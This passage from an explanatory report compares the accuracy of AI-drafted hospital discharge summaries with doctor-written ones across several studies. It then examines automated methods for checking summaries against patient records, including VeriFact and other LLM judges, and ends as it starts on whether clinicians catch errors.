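The new reporting pathway should make more cases visible, but calculating an injury rate would also require knowing how many summaries clinicians used and what share of injuries they reported. If reports rise over the next year, the cause could be more harm, wider use of AI, or people now having somewhere to send them.

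## AI summaries compared with those doctors write

An error rate for AI summaries means little unless it is compared with the rate for doctors. Doctors' summaries also contain mistakes, and a hospital without a drafting tool relies on them.

### How accurate doctors' own summaries are

The most often cited count for doctors' notes is about one error and four omissions per note. It comes from *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco and colleagues, 2022), whose main purpose was to test automatic scores for AI-written notes. Five clinicians listened to recordings of mock consultations and took their own notes. For each consultation, they then read and corrected five notes, four by AI models and one by the doctor who had held the consultation. They recorded every incorrect statement and omission in a table and marked whether each was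 critical.

An incorrect statement was a sentence with at least one factual error, judged against the recording. An omission was a medical fact that the note should have included but didn't, so what counted as one depended a good deal on each clinician's idea of a complete note. The doctors may also have written less than usual because no one would use their notes to treat a patient.

This count is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 0.42 unsupported and 3.8 omitted sentences per note in the Tortus experiments, though those also used mock consultations. The Tortus team counted omitted sentences, while Moramarco and colleagues counted omitted facts, and the two teams defined false statements differently. GPT-4's lower count of false statements and similar count of omissions are therefore not reliable evidence of how it compares with doctors.

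*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018) found 163 errors in 75 discharge summaries that doctors had dictated and signed, or 2.2 each. Of these, 114 were slips in general English and 49 affected clinical information, including nine errors in diagnoses and six in medications. The speech recognition software originally made 3,892 errors. Professional transcriptionists cut the number to 195, and 163 remained once the doctors had signed. The count covers only errors in transcribing what the doctor said, so it leaves out anything the doctor forgot to dictate.

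A clinician can easily forget details when writing a summary, because one person often has to reconstruct a stay that many people documented. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* lists admission notes, ward rounds, operation notes and test results among the places that may hold the information.

Some of those notes are out of date. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) describe how overworked clinicians copy passages forward from earlier notes without editing them, so a line such as "day 2 of antibiotics" can still appear on day 6. Copied text also makes it harder to compare doctors' summaries with AI ones, because a summary from either that repeats the old line agrees with the record.

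Doctors also often fail to mention tests whose results are pending when the patient goes home, like the lung biopsy in the invented record. An AI draft can include such a test only if the model's input mentions it. In the Dutch hospital's evaluation, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, the model received laboratory results only if a clinician had mentioned them in a note.

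### Similar quality but more errors in San Francisco

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison of errors. Williams also led the study of GPT-4's emergency summaries, but this one covers admitted patients. The team randomly chose 100 stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco, and had GPT-4 Turbo write the narrative part of each discharge summary from the notes.

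Twenty-two senior physicians compared these narratives with the ones doctors had written at the time, without knowing which was which. Fourteen worked in hospitals and eight in primary care or nursing facilities, settings that receive such summaries. Two hospital physicians independently checked each pair against the full notes, and a third person merged their lists of errors.

The physicians rated the overall quality of the AI's summaries at 3.67 out of 5 and the doctors' at 3.77, a difference that could be due to chance, and had no clear preference. They found the AI's summaries more concise and coherent but less comprehensive. The two sets of summaries differed more in their errors than in their overall quality.

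| Average per summary | AI | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Unsupported statements | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential harm of one error (0–7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Potential harm of the whole summary (0–7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The doctors made at least as many unsupported statements as GPT-4 Turbo did. Some of the doctors' unsupported statements may have been true, because a doctor who has just spoken to the patient can know things that nobody wrote down. A reviewer with only the notes will find no support for them.

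The two rows on harm differ mostly because the AI made more errors per summary, though its errors were no worse on average than the doctors'. Multiplying errors per summary by harm per error gives 2.91 × 1.35 = 3.9 points for the average AI summary and 1.82 × 1.34 = 2.4 points for the average doctor's. The AI's total is about 60% higher, as is its number of errors. As with error counts, the figure per summary is more useful to a hospital.

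The reviewers' whole-summary scores are much lower than these totals because the reviewers judged each summary overall and did not add up its errors. The merged list also includes errors that only one reviewer noticed, and the other reviewer might have scored the same summary as harmless. The gap between AI and doctors is wider on the whole-summary scores, where the AI's score is 2.3 times the doctors'. Perhaps several errors in one summary worried reviewers more than the same errors would have separately, but the study didn't test this.

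Both averages are below 1, the score for distress or inconvenience. Six of the AI's errors and five of the doctors' scored 4 or more, meaning potential for permanent harm, and all but one of these eleven were omissions. The AI made more errors overall but only one more of this severity, although with so few such errors, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Editing drafts in New York

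Small and colleagues studied how much work an AI draft leaves for the doctor who finishes it. Epic's tool, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote a hospital course for each of 100 general medicine stays of four to eight days at NYU Langone Health in December 2023. At least one author worked for Epic.

Ten doctors in training then edited both the AI's version and the one the patient's own clinicians had written, without being told which was which. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to edit each version. They aimed to make each hospital course complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations, which the team defined as unsupported or wrong statements.

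The residents changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the clinicians'. Part of this difference comes from length, because the AI's drafts averaged 282 words and the clinicians' 226, and the same edit is a smaller share of a longer text. The residents changed an average of 617 characters in each AI draft and 782 in each clinician's, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they added far fewer characters to the AI drafts (197 compared with 359). That probably matters more to a busy doctor, who can delete a sentence on sight but has to search the record for a missing fact.

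Eight senior physicians then compared the edited pairs, again without knowing who wrote each version. Two physicians reviewed each pair, for 200 comparisons in all. They rated the AI-based versions as clearly more complete, and the AI-based and clinicians' versions as similar overall. On confabulations, they saw no difference in 129 comparisons, favored the clinicians' version in 52 and the AI-based version in 19. In 43 of the 52, they rated the clinicians' version only slightly better.

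The texts that began as AI drafts contained somewhat more false statements, even after a doctor had edited them. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, point out that the residents did not know the patients and may have had too little time to spot subtle errors. A doctor who had looked after the patient for a week might have done better. Less editing doesn't always mean that a draft was more accurate, because doctors also leave text unchanged when they miss an error. The reviewers saw only the edited versions, so it is impossible to say how many false statements the residents had removed.

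### A large advantage for AI in London

The AI did far better in the largest comparison, *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, 2026), which covered 1,294 stays at five London hospitals. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, wrote the summaries for about half the stays, and the rest kept the clinician's original. According to Imperial College London, where the research took place, 12 doctors who routinely write discharge summaries assessed them without knowing which ones the AI had written. They considered 92% of the AI's summaries fit to sign with at most minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'.

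The large comparison appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2026. Imperial's web page attributes it to *JMIR AI*, which published the team's earlier development work on 52 stays.

The reviewers also rated the potential for harm from missing or incorrect information. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports a harm score of 3 or more for the clinical summary in 26.2% of AI summaries and 45.1% of clinicians' summaries. For the plan and requested actions, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%.

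Reviewers could judge a summary fit to sign and still give it a high harm score. They judged only 8% of the AI's summaries unfit to sign, but gave 26.8% a harm score of 3 or more for the plan. At least 18% or so were therefore judged fit to sign despite content or an omission that a reviewer considered potentially harmful. For the clinicians' summaries, the figure is at least 21%. Presumably the reviewers thought a minor change would fix the problem, which is reassuring only if the doctor who signs makes that change.

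The clinicians' 70% is the more surprising number. These were finished documents from real stays, and doctors who do the same job would not have signed three in ten of them without major changes. The AI summaries' advantage of 22 percentage points over these documents is hard to dismiss, even though each patient had only one version and the two groups of patients may have differed somewhat.

The AI had an advantage over the doctors because its prompt had been developed with clinicians. In the earlier study, resident doctors helped to design the prompt, and the main question on their form was whether they would put their name to the summary. They rejected 47% of summaries from the first version of the prompt and 18% from the second, although the form for the second version also let them answer "yes, with minor changes". The prompt followed national guidance on what a discharge summary should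 contain. Yesil says the prompt in the large study was also designed with clinicians, so it had probably benefited from this work. Hospitals are entitled to tune their software this way, but some of the gain may come from the template, and doctors who had to follow the same template might also have written better summaries.

### Results that favor doctors

Doctors wrote clearly better medical histories than ChatGPT-4o in a small randomized trial with 20 young patients who had knee problems (*Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT-4o in critical clinical dimensions*, 2026). ChatGPT-4o worked from transcripts of the consultations, and three orthopedic specialists rated the histories without knowing which were human-written. On a six-point scale, the doctors' histories averaged 5.2 and ChatGPT's 4.5.

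ChatGPT did worst on the order of events, locations in the body and how the accident had happened, and about as well as the doctors on writing style and earlier treatment. The specialists noted inconsistent timing in 14 of 60 evaluations and missing details of the accident in 21. Each summary had three evaluations, so as few as five summaries could account for the 14. The pattern is still plausible, because a transcript records only words. If a boy points at his knee and says "it hurts here", the doctor can see where he means, but the transcript doesn't include it.

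The Dutch evaluation found a smaller gap between doctors and AI. Eight clinicians at the University Medical Center in Groningen rated 292 pairs of discharge summaries, and the median total score was 14 out of 15 for both the doctors and GPT-4o. The doctors' summaries were more complete and the AI's more concise. For 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's, both reviewers said they would trust the summary in routine care. Both reviewers rejected nine of the AI's summaries and none of the doctors'.

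Those nine are more informative than the medians, because most scores were too close to the maximum to show much difference. Twenty of the AI's summaries (6.8%) scored 2 or less for completeness. Ten of these left out the clinical course, which is what a hospital course is mainly meant to describe.

### Why the studies disagree

The four comparisons of discharge summaries differ in several ways that could affect who comes out ahead.

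| | San Francisco | New York | London | Groningen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
| Length of stay | 3–6 days | 4–8 days | Median 3 days | No set limit |
| AI text | Unedited | Edited by residents | Unedited | Unedited |
| Reviewers' access to the record | All notes from the stay | Ten minutes | Full record | None |
| More complete | Doctors | AI | AI | Doctors |
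| Overall result | Similar quality, more AI errors | Similar quality, more AI confabulations | AI better | Similar scores, doctors more trusted |

The choice of model explains little of the variation in results. GPT-4o did worse than doctors in the orthopedic trial and matched them in Groningen, while the smaller GPT-4o mini did much better than doctors in London. All of these models are now well behind the best available, so the studies can't show how a current model would compare with doctors. A better model would probably make fewer errors from the same notes, but it still couldn't report what the notes leave out.

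Longer summaries tended to be more complete. In New York the AI's drafts were longer than the clinicians', and reviewers found the edited versions more complete. In Groningen the AI's drafts were much shorter, averaging 124 words compared with 204, and reviewers found them less complete. In San Francisco the AI text was more concise and less comprehensive. Epic's tool in New York let the user choose a preferred length, so a hospital could make its summaries more complete by changing that setting, though they would take longer to read.

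The stays were mostly short. The San Francisco team excluded any stay with more than 31,000 tokens of notes because of the context window of the GPT-4 model available when they planned the study. Doctors most need help with long, complicated stays, where both they and the software are also most likely to miss something. These comparisons give little idea of whether doctors or the software would do worse on such stays.

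The documents reviewers are given affect which errors they can find. The Groningen reviewers had only the two summaries and, according to the study, identified no hallucinations. Without the patient record, they could notice only statements that were implausible or that differed between the versions. An invented follow-up appointment with a suitable specialist would look plausible. The team defends this design by arguing that family doctors also read discharge summaries without the record. That is a good reason to ask such readers whether a summary is clear, but they cannot judge whether it is faithful without the record.

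Reviewers may also guess which summaries the AI wrote. In earlier work by the Groningen group, clinicians correctly identified most of the AI's summaries without being told the source. If some reviewers distrust AI on principle, they would give its summaries lower ratings for trust, but the number of errors would not change.

Studies also differ in whether they use the doctor's summary as the standard or evaluate it alongside the AI summary. When it is the standard, its own omissions aren't counted, so it cannot come out worse than the AI summary. All four teams in the table avoided this by rating the AI and doctor summaries separately or against each other. The San Francisco team went furthest, checking both against the same notes.

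Scoring summaries against a checklist can favor AI that works through a whole chart over a doctor, who may leave out a minor item on purpose. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* scored summaries for 401 newborns in intensive care against a list of 72 possible items. The AI scored higher than clinicians on every measure, with the largest gap in completeness. Only around a tenth of the possible comparisons could be scored, mainly because many items did not apply to every baby.

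Finally, the studies compare AI with different kinds of doctors. The doctor's summary may come from a specialist writing about one knee or a tired resident summarizing a stay that five colleagues documented. Emergency physicians writing one-liners have even less time. *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department* covered 99 visits in San Francisco. In that study, 21 emergency physicians rated the AI's one-liners 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy and their colleagues' 3.40. The AI had drawn on notes from several earlier visits, which a doctor in a busy department may not have had time to open.

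### Is it enough to match doctors?

Many supporters of AI drafts argue that the drafts need only be as good as what doctors write now, because a hospital that rejects a tool for its mistakes leaves patients with the doctor's mistakes instead. Yesil makes a version of this argument, calling the usual standard of discharge notes "remarkably flawed". Based on the London figures, insisting on a faultless tool would have left more patients with summaries that reviewers considered potentially harmful.

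This is a sound reply to anyone who demands perfection, but matching doctors can mean several things. In San Francisco the AI matched doctors on overall quality and harm per error, but not on the number of errors or harm per summary. A hospital has to choose the measure before it sees the results, or it could pick one on which the tool passes. It also has to choose which doctors to compare the tool with, because the 70% in London reflects the conditions under which people wrote those summaries. More time or a better template might raise it.

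The comparison should also include the text that reaches the patient's next doctor, which for most discharge summaries is an AI draft edited by a clinician. The urgent care journal JUCM describes a South Korean study of emergency discharge notes in which six physicians worked on 50 cases, writing 300 notes without AI and 300 with its help. The study also rated 300 unedited AI drafts. Notes written with AI help scored higher than those written without it for correctness (4.38 compared with 4.20 out of 5) and completeness (4.23 compared with 4.03). The unedited drafts scored higher still for completeness (4.34), apparently because the physicians had cut some material that the raters wanted to keep. Together with the New York result, this suggests that editing can make a draft better in one respect and worse in another, and that it may not make up for a weak draft.

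A more serious objection is that equal error rates can hide different kinds of error. Doctors' mistakes are often easy to recognize, as most of those in the dictated summaries were, while an AI's tend to be fluent and plausible. The San Francisco results only partly support this objection. Doctors there made as many unsupported statements as the AI, and the worst errors by both were nearly all omissions. In discharge summaries, the kinds of error doctors and AI make may differ less than people who worry about hallucinations expect.

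The concern that an AI tool will repeat the same error is stronger. Suppose doctors and the tool each make one serious error in every 200 summaries, and a region produces 100,000 summaries a year. Either way, 500 patients get a seriously wrong summary. The doctors' errors will be of many kinds and affect many sorts of patient. If the tool's errors come mainly from a single fault, such as leaving out instructions to restart a paused blood thinner, nearly all 500 will affect people who take blood thinners. For those patients, the tool would be far more dangerous than a doctor, despite having the same overall error rate.

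A second reader, the usual safeguard, might also miss such a fault. A family doctor who wonders about the missing drug may check a chart summary, but if the same model wrote it, it may leave out the same instruction. Because Epic has a large market share, this could happen in many hospitals at once, and they may have little power to prevent it. In Groningen, Epic chose and maintained the model, the hospital could not replace it, and Epic kept the exact wording of the prompt secret.

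None of the blinded comparisons would reliably detect this fault, because they average results across one hundred to several hundred patients, of whom only a few may have the condition that triggers it. To detect it, a hospital would have to test for it specifically, for instance by collecting 50 stays in which a doctor paused a blood thinner and checking each summary for the instruction to restart it.

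A fault that software repeats is easier to correct, once someone has found it, than the habits of a thousand doctors. The New York tool often got the order of events wrong because small context windows forced it to summarize summaries. Newer models can take in more text at once, which Small and colleagues say has removed the need for this workaround. One update can bring such a fix to every hospital with the product, but it could spread a new fault just as quickly.

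## Automated checks of a summary against the record

A hospital has to compare many summaries with their records to find a fault that an AI tool repeats, which is slow when people do it. To build a test for VeriFact, their system for checking clinical text against a patient's record, Chung and colleagues had 25 clinicians judge whether records supported 13,290 statements. Three clinicians judged each statement, and the work took 1,618 hours in total, or about 2.4 minutes per judgment. At that rate, one clinician would need more than an hour to check a summary with 30 claims. Software could check every draft, but this would help only if its verdicts were reliable enough to act on.

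### Word-overlap scores

Older automatic scores such as ROUGE and BLEU count the words that a summary shares with a reference, usually a human-written summary, without comparing the summary with the patient's record. ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference's wording appears in the summary, while BLEU mainly measures how much of the summary's wording appears in the reference.

Suppose a doctor's summary says, "She should not restart warfarin. She should take metoprolol 25 mg daily." The table shows scores for two AI versions on the simplest form of ROUGE, which counts matching single words. The score here combines the share of words in each text that match the other.

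| AI version | Words in common | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "She should restart warfarin. She should take metoprolol 250 mg daily." | 10 | 87% |
| "Keep warfarin on hold. Her metoprolol dose is 25 mg a day." | 4 | 33% |

Scores based on matching words can rate a summary with an error that could kill the patient far higher than a faithful summary worded differently. Dropping "not" lowers the score no more than dropping "she", and a tenfold dose error counts as one mismatched word. BERTScore, a newer measure, compares numerical representations of words in context, so it can recognize some paraphrases. However, *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* reports that both kinds of score correlate poorly with human ratings of medical text and are not sensitive enough to factual accuracy.

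The reference may also be a poor standard. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Many of these discrepancies were missing facts. A concise note can reasonably leave some of those facts out, but an AI summary that includes them loses points when it is scored against the note.

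### Checking one claim at a time

A claim-level checker compares the summary with the record itself, so it needs no reference. VeriFact works in four steps:

1. An LLM splits the summary into claims. It also splits every note in the record into short facts, which the software stores in a searchable database.
2. For each claim, the software searches the database for facts with a similar meaning or the same words. A second model ranks the results, and the software keeps up to 50, each with the type of note, its author and the time.
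3. An LLM judge reads the claim alongside these facts. It labels the claim supported, not supported (contradicted or only partly supported) or not addressed, and gives a reason.
4. The software adds up the labels and produces a score sheet for the whole summary.

One AI summary in the study was about a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection. VeriFact found 27 of its 30 claims supported, two not supported and one not addressed. The summary attributed the man's breathing tube to worsening septic shock, but it was placed for a procedure, according to the nursing notes. An explanation of this discrepancy, with the relevant notes, is more useful to a clinician than a score of 90%.

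Each step can introduce mistakes. One summary listed several tests, then several conditions that the tests had found no evidence of. The splitter turned this into a claim that a heart ultrasound had found no infection around the eye, which that test cannot detect. Checking whole sentences avoids this problem but gives a single label to a sentence that mixes true and false claims.

The search had the largest effect on VeriFact's results. Agreement with clinicians rose as the system retrieved more facts and was still rising at 50 facts, the most the team's hardware allowed.

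### VeriFact's agreement with clinicians

The test used two hospital courses for each of 100 patients from a Boston hospital's intensive care records. One came from the original discharge summary, and Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote the other. The standard was the majority label among three clinicians, and further reviewers settled cases where all three disagreed. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the final version of the dataset, which contains 13,070 statements, slightly fewer than in the preprint.

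The preprint's headline comparison uses different units of text. VeriFact's 92.7% agreement is for whole sentences, while the 88.5% agreement between clinicians is for single claims. Chung and colleagues suggest from these figures that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician's ability to check facts.

| AI-written hospital courses | VeriFact and the majority label | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|
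| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

For single claims, the two figures are almost the same. They also measure different things, because a majority label contains fewer mistakes than one person's labels. If two clinicians each labeled 94% of claims correctly, made their mistakes independently, and had only two labels to choose from, they would agree on 88.7% of claims (0.94² + 0.06²). So clinicians who agree with each other 88.5% of the time could each be more accurate than VeriFact. The study is good evidence that VeriFact comes close to clinicians, but not that it surpasses them.

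*NEJM AI* published the study in December 2025. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) quotes 93.2%, apparently from the published version, next to the same 88.5% for clinicians. The 93.2% figure does not resolve the difficulty with the comparison.

Clinicians agreed much less about errors. For claims in AI-written text that at least one of the three clinicians had labeled not supported, agreement was only 34%. Selecting claims this way lowers the figure because it excludes claims that all three accepted. Still, 34% is about what one would expect if only one clinician objected to each claim and the other two agreed with each other. It is hard to say how well software finds unsupported claims when clinicians so often disagree about which claims are unsupported.

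VeriFact did worse on doctor-written hospital courses. Even with "not supported" and "not addressed" merged, it matched the clinicians on 79.2% of individual claims. As in the San Francisco comparison, the doctors knew things that were not in the available notes. Chung and colleagues expect a similar drop when a clinician edits an AI draft and adds undocumented information. This kind of check therefore works best on the draft before anyone edits it.

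### Judges that grade the whole summary

Other LLM judges grade a summary as a whole. The Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument (PDSQI-9) is a form for rating a summary on nine attributes, including accuracy, thoroughness and organization, mostly on a scale of 1 to 5. A physician needs about ten minutes to complete it for each summary.

A team from the University of Wisconsin and Epic tested whether an LLM could fill in the form instead. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* reports that the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents per summary. On 40 test summaries, its intraclass correlation with seven physicians (a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect) was 0.818, compared with 0.867 among the physicians themselves.

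This is a strong result, but the method makes the judge look slightly better than it is. The team compared the median of seven runs of the model with the median of seven physicians' scores, and medians vary less than single ratings. The type of correlation they used also measures consistency, not exact agreement, so scoring every summary one point too high would not lower a judge's result. The o3-mini judge's scores typically matched the physicians' or were one point higher. That hardly matters to a hospital comparing two versions of a tool, but a hospital that rejects drafts below a fixed score would accept too many.

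Having several LLMs discuss the scores didn't help, and the best group reached only 0.768. In one case, two of the LLMs gave a summary full marks for organization and the group adopted that score, although the physicians' median was 3. Working alone, o3-mini detected a misdated event and also gave the summary a 3.

Precise scoring rules probably help models grade more consistently. Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same details without written rules, and the models agreed barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.18). Two models with written rules reached 0.66. The two tests used different models and details, so the rules may not account for the whole difference.

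Results were less encouraging in Germany, where Pakull and colleagues compared six AI judges with clinical experts on texts from a university hospital. They used only models that a hospital can run on its own computers, because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside companies. On summaries of clinical reports, all six judges' scores were further from the experts' median than individual experts' scores typically were.

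The German team also tested whether judges could find clinically harmful content in letters to cancer patients. The judges caught between 13% and 90% of it, depending on the model and prompt. The judge that caught 90% had the lowest overall agreement with the experts, which suggests that it also raised many false alarms. A version of the same model built for step-by-step reasoning caught only 62% with the same prompt. A hospital therefore can't assume that a judge that did well elsewhere will do well on the hospital's documents, or that a model that reasons more will find more errors.

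Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, asked judges the simpler question of whether a piece of AI-written text is safe to use. Twelve physicians graded 840 texts from 1 (no risk) to 4 (high risk), with grades 3 and 4 counting as unsafe. The texts included summaries of radiology reports and consultations. The physicians didn't know that the team had told the models that wrote the texts to include errors of varying severity.

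Without special training, GPT-4o recognized 83.5% of the unsafe texts and 86.1% of the safe ones. Models did much worse at choosing among the four grades. The best reached an F1 score of only 58.7%, where 100% would mean it matched the physicians' grade every time. All the texts were based on fairly short sources, so the test doesn't measure how well a judge would search a long chart.

The team's training method, MedVAL, needs no labels from physicians. One model writes both a clean text and a deliberately damaged one, another estimates how badly each is damaged, and only examples on which the two models closely agree go into the training set. Before this training, Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, recognized 8.6% of the unsafe texts and 96% of the safe ones. Afterward, it recognized 91.9% of the unsafe texts but 56% of the safe ones. GPT-4o missed somewhat more unsafe texts after training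 but raised fewer false alarms.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The better of these trade-offs depends on how common errors are. The MedVAL team planted errors in its test texts, so more than half were unsafe, judging by the published rates. Errors are much rarer in ordinary drafts. In the notes that Asgari and colleagues examined, about 15 in every 1,000 sentences were unsupported.

Suppose a checker flags 90% of unsupported sentences (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of supported ones (its specificity). The table shows roughly what it would do with 1,000 sentences.

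| | Unsupported | Supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 13.5 | 49 | 63 |
| Passed | 1.5 | 936 | 937 |
| All sentences | 15 | 985 | 1,000 |

Only about one in five of the 63 flags is correct, even though the checker judges about 95% of all sentences correctly. At 29 sentences per note, the average in the Tortus study, a clinician would see nearly two flags per note, but the flags would identify a real error in fewer than half of the notes. The checker is far more reliable on the 937 sentences it passes, of which only 1.5 are wrong.

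A more sensitive checker would barely change the share of flags that are right. Even with a sensitivity of 100%, the share would be only 23%. Raising the specificity to 99% instead would bring it to 58%, because most sentences are supported and even a small error rate on them produces many false alarms. The share would also be higher for worse summaries. If 100 of the 1,000 sentences were unsupported, two-thirds of the original checker's flags would be right.

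At Duke University's hospitals, Gao, Balu and colleagues used a modified version of VeriFact, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, to check 70 outputs from their chart-search tool, Scout (*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*). The judge flagged 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies. The team then checked every claim for five patients by hand.

| Judge's verdict | Claims | Verdict correct |
|---|---|---|
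| Supported | 170 | 170 |
| Unsupported | 17 | 6 |

The chart supported 11 of the 17 flagged claims. The judge wrongly flagged about 6% of the supported claims, close to the 5% in the invented example. Two of the six correct flags were for claims that were true but lacked a proper citation, so only four of the 17 flags were for wrong content. If the same proportions held for all 51 flags, about 12 would be for wrong content, though five patients are too few for a firm estimate.

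Some of the false alarms arose because the judge failed to find evidence that Scout had correctly cited. In others, the judge marked a fair rewording as inaccurate or flagged the omission of something irrelevant to the question. Better searches and clearer instructions could reduce all of these errors. *Beyond Literal Summarization* adds that a judge may need outside lists of equivalent drug names and medical terms, because a model may not have learned them all.

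The judge caught all six unsupported claims in the sample. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a checker that catches only 60% of errors would still catch all six about one time in twenty. For now, Gao and colleagues treat the judge as a screening tool and have clinicians review each new use of Scout.

The same caution applies to Stanford's figure of 2.33 errors per ChatEHR summary, because it also counts what a judge flagged. The true number could be much lower, but the Duke result can't be used to correct it because the judge and the task were different.

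### What a checker can overlook

If the same model writes and checks a summary, it may make the same mistake twice. Doctors use "d/c" to mean both "discharge" and "discontinue". A model that misreads "metoprolol d/c" to mean that the patient should go home on the drug could write this in the summary and then accept the note as support for it. In the VeriFact study, the same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims.

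Researchers have mostly studied a related problem, whether judges favor AI-written text. The Wisconsin team found no sign that GPT-4o favored its own summaries, which it often rated lower than another judge did. The German team showed each judge a human-written and an AI-written discharge summary in both orders. When reversing the order changed a judge's choice, the change favored the AI's summary more often than the human's.

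Pakull and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward AI text, but a preference for whichever summary came first might produce much the same pattern. Neither study tested whether a judge overlooks the mistakes its own model tends to make. Using a different company's model as the judge is a sensible precaution, though two models trained on similar text may still misread the same abbreviation.

A claim-level checker checks only the claims in a summary, so omissions need a separate check. Fox and colleagues tested two fact-listing methods. The more cautious one flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and only 2.7% of complete ones, and named the missing fact each time. It gave the opposite result from the best ordinary judge on ten notes, and a physician who didn't know which method had produced which result agreed with the fact-listing method on all ten. Such a check is precise enough to be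 useful, but it misses about three-quarters of the notes with an omission.

OmitEHR's ranked lists produce more false leads. Lin and colleagues showed two clinicians ten suggested omissions per summary, and on average the clinicians agreed that 2.84 of them were important. In 24 of the 25 cases, they agreed on at least one important omission. The lists are therefore worthwhile for an audit, but in daily use a clinician would have to read about seven disputed or unimportant suggestions to find three that matter.

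Finally, a checker that relies on the record inherits the record's mistakes. VeriFact treats every note as true, so an old error can support a false claim even after a later note has corrected it. Adding dates to the retrieved facts did not improve its verdicts, and Chung and colleagues suggest that the judge made little use of them. In the earlier warfarin example, such a judge might approve "takes warfarin" because of the March medication list, even when it is also given the June letter. GPT-4.1 did better in the Duke sample, where it correctly flagged some outdated information that newer notes contradicted.

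When records are missing, for example because a patient is new to the hospital and no earlier notes have arrived, the checker will label many true statements "not addressed."

### Using detected errors to improve summaries

Software can also pass the flags back to a model, which corrects the draft before a clinician sees it. Seethakantha and colleagues tested this on summaries of the hospital course that a model wrote for patients. A detector marks suspicious passages, the model revises them, and the cycle repeats until the detector finds nothing more or the software reaches a fixed limit. Clinicians who didn't know which method had produced each summary counted the errors.

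| Method, with Llama-3.1-8B | Errors |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 29 |
| Revision without a detector | 31 |
| Revision with a detector | 22 |
| Training on pairs of original and revised summaries | 15 |
| Training on summaries that clinicians wrote | 57 |

Asking the model to revise its draft helped overall only when the detector pointed out the errors. Without the detector, the model removed most of the contradicted facts, but unsupported statements about medication rose from one to six. These are small counts from one set of records.

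Training the model to prefer the revised summaries gave the best result and also avoids repeated checks later. But contradicted facts stayed at eight after this training, even though revising with the same detector had cut them to one. The gain also depends on how good the model is to begin with. Google's small Gemma model made 15 errors before the training and 13 after, according to a single clinician.

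Training on the clinicians' own summaries nearly doubled the number of errors, probably because clinicians draw on more than the hospital course, so the model learned to add details that its source doesn't contain. Hospitals that train a model on their old discharge documents could have the same problem. GPT-5, with a plain prompt, made 36 errors, more than the much smaller Llama model, though the clinicians rated GPT-5's summaries as more coherent and relevant. The error counts are not adjusted for summary length.

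Piya and Beheshti's system, AgenticSum, combines two signals to find passages that need correcting: how much the model attended to the source while writing each sentence, and whether an LLM judges that the source supports the sentence. Attention alone is not enough, since a model can attend closely to "no fracture" and still write "fracture". The system rewrites the flagged sentences and stops when its scores settle, it finds no new problems, or it reaches a set number of rounds.

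In a survey, 23 people rated the severity of hallucinations from 1 to 5. Average ratings fell from 3.74 to 1.91 for a psychiatric case, from 3.91 to 2.09 for a heart and lung case, and from 4.13 to 1.96 for a cancer case. The improvements are large, but they come from three pairs of summaries, and at most eight raters had a medical degree. The difference was much smaller on a larger set of hospital records, where an LLM judge gave AgenticSum 1.88 for hallucination and an ordinary small Llama model 2.11.

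AgenticSum also shortens the record before the model writes anything. The correction step uses only the shortened version, so it can remove unsupported statements but can't restore facts that were dropped earlier. Piya and Beheshti acknowledge that subtle omissions remain a problem.

False flags matter more when software acts on them automatically. If four out of five flags are wrong, as in the invented example, the model will mostly revise correct sentences and may damage some of them. Seethakantha and colleagues partly guard against this by instructing the model to keep a flagged passage if the source supports it. That only helps if the model can correctly identify false flags. No clinician sees the sentences it wrongly changes or deletes.

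## Whether clinicians catch errors in AI drafts

The usual reassurance about AI scribes, as Fox and colleagues note in their audit of three of them, is that a clinician signs every note. Hospitals rely on the same safeguard for AI-drafted discharge summaries. For it to protect the patient, the clinician has to:

1. be able to reach the source record,
2. have time to consult it,
3. notice the error,
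4. correct it, and
5. add no new error while editing.

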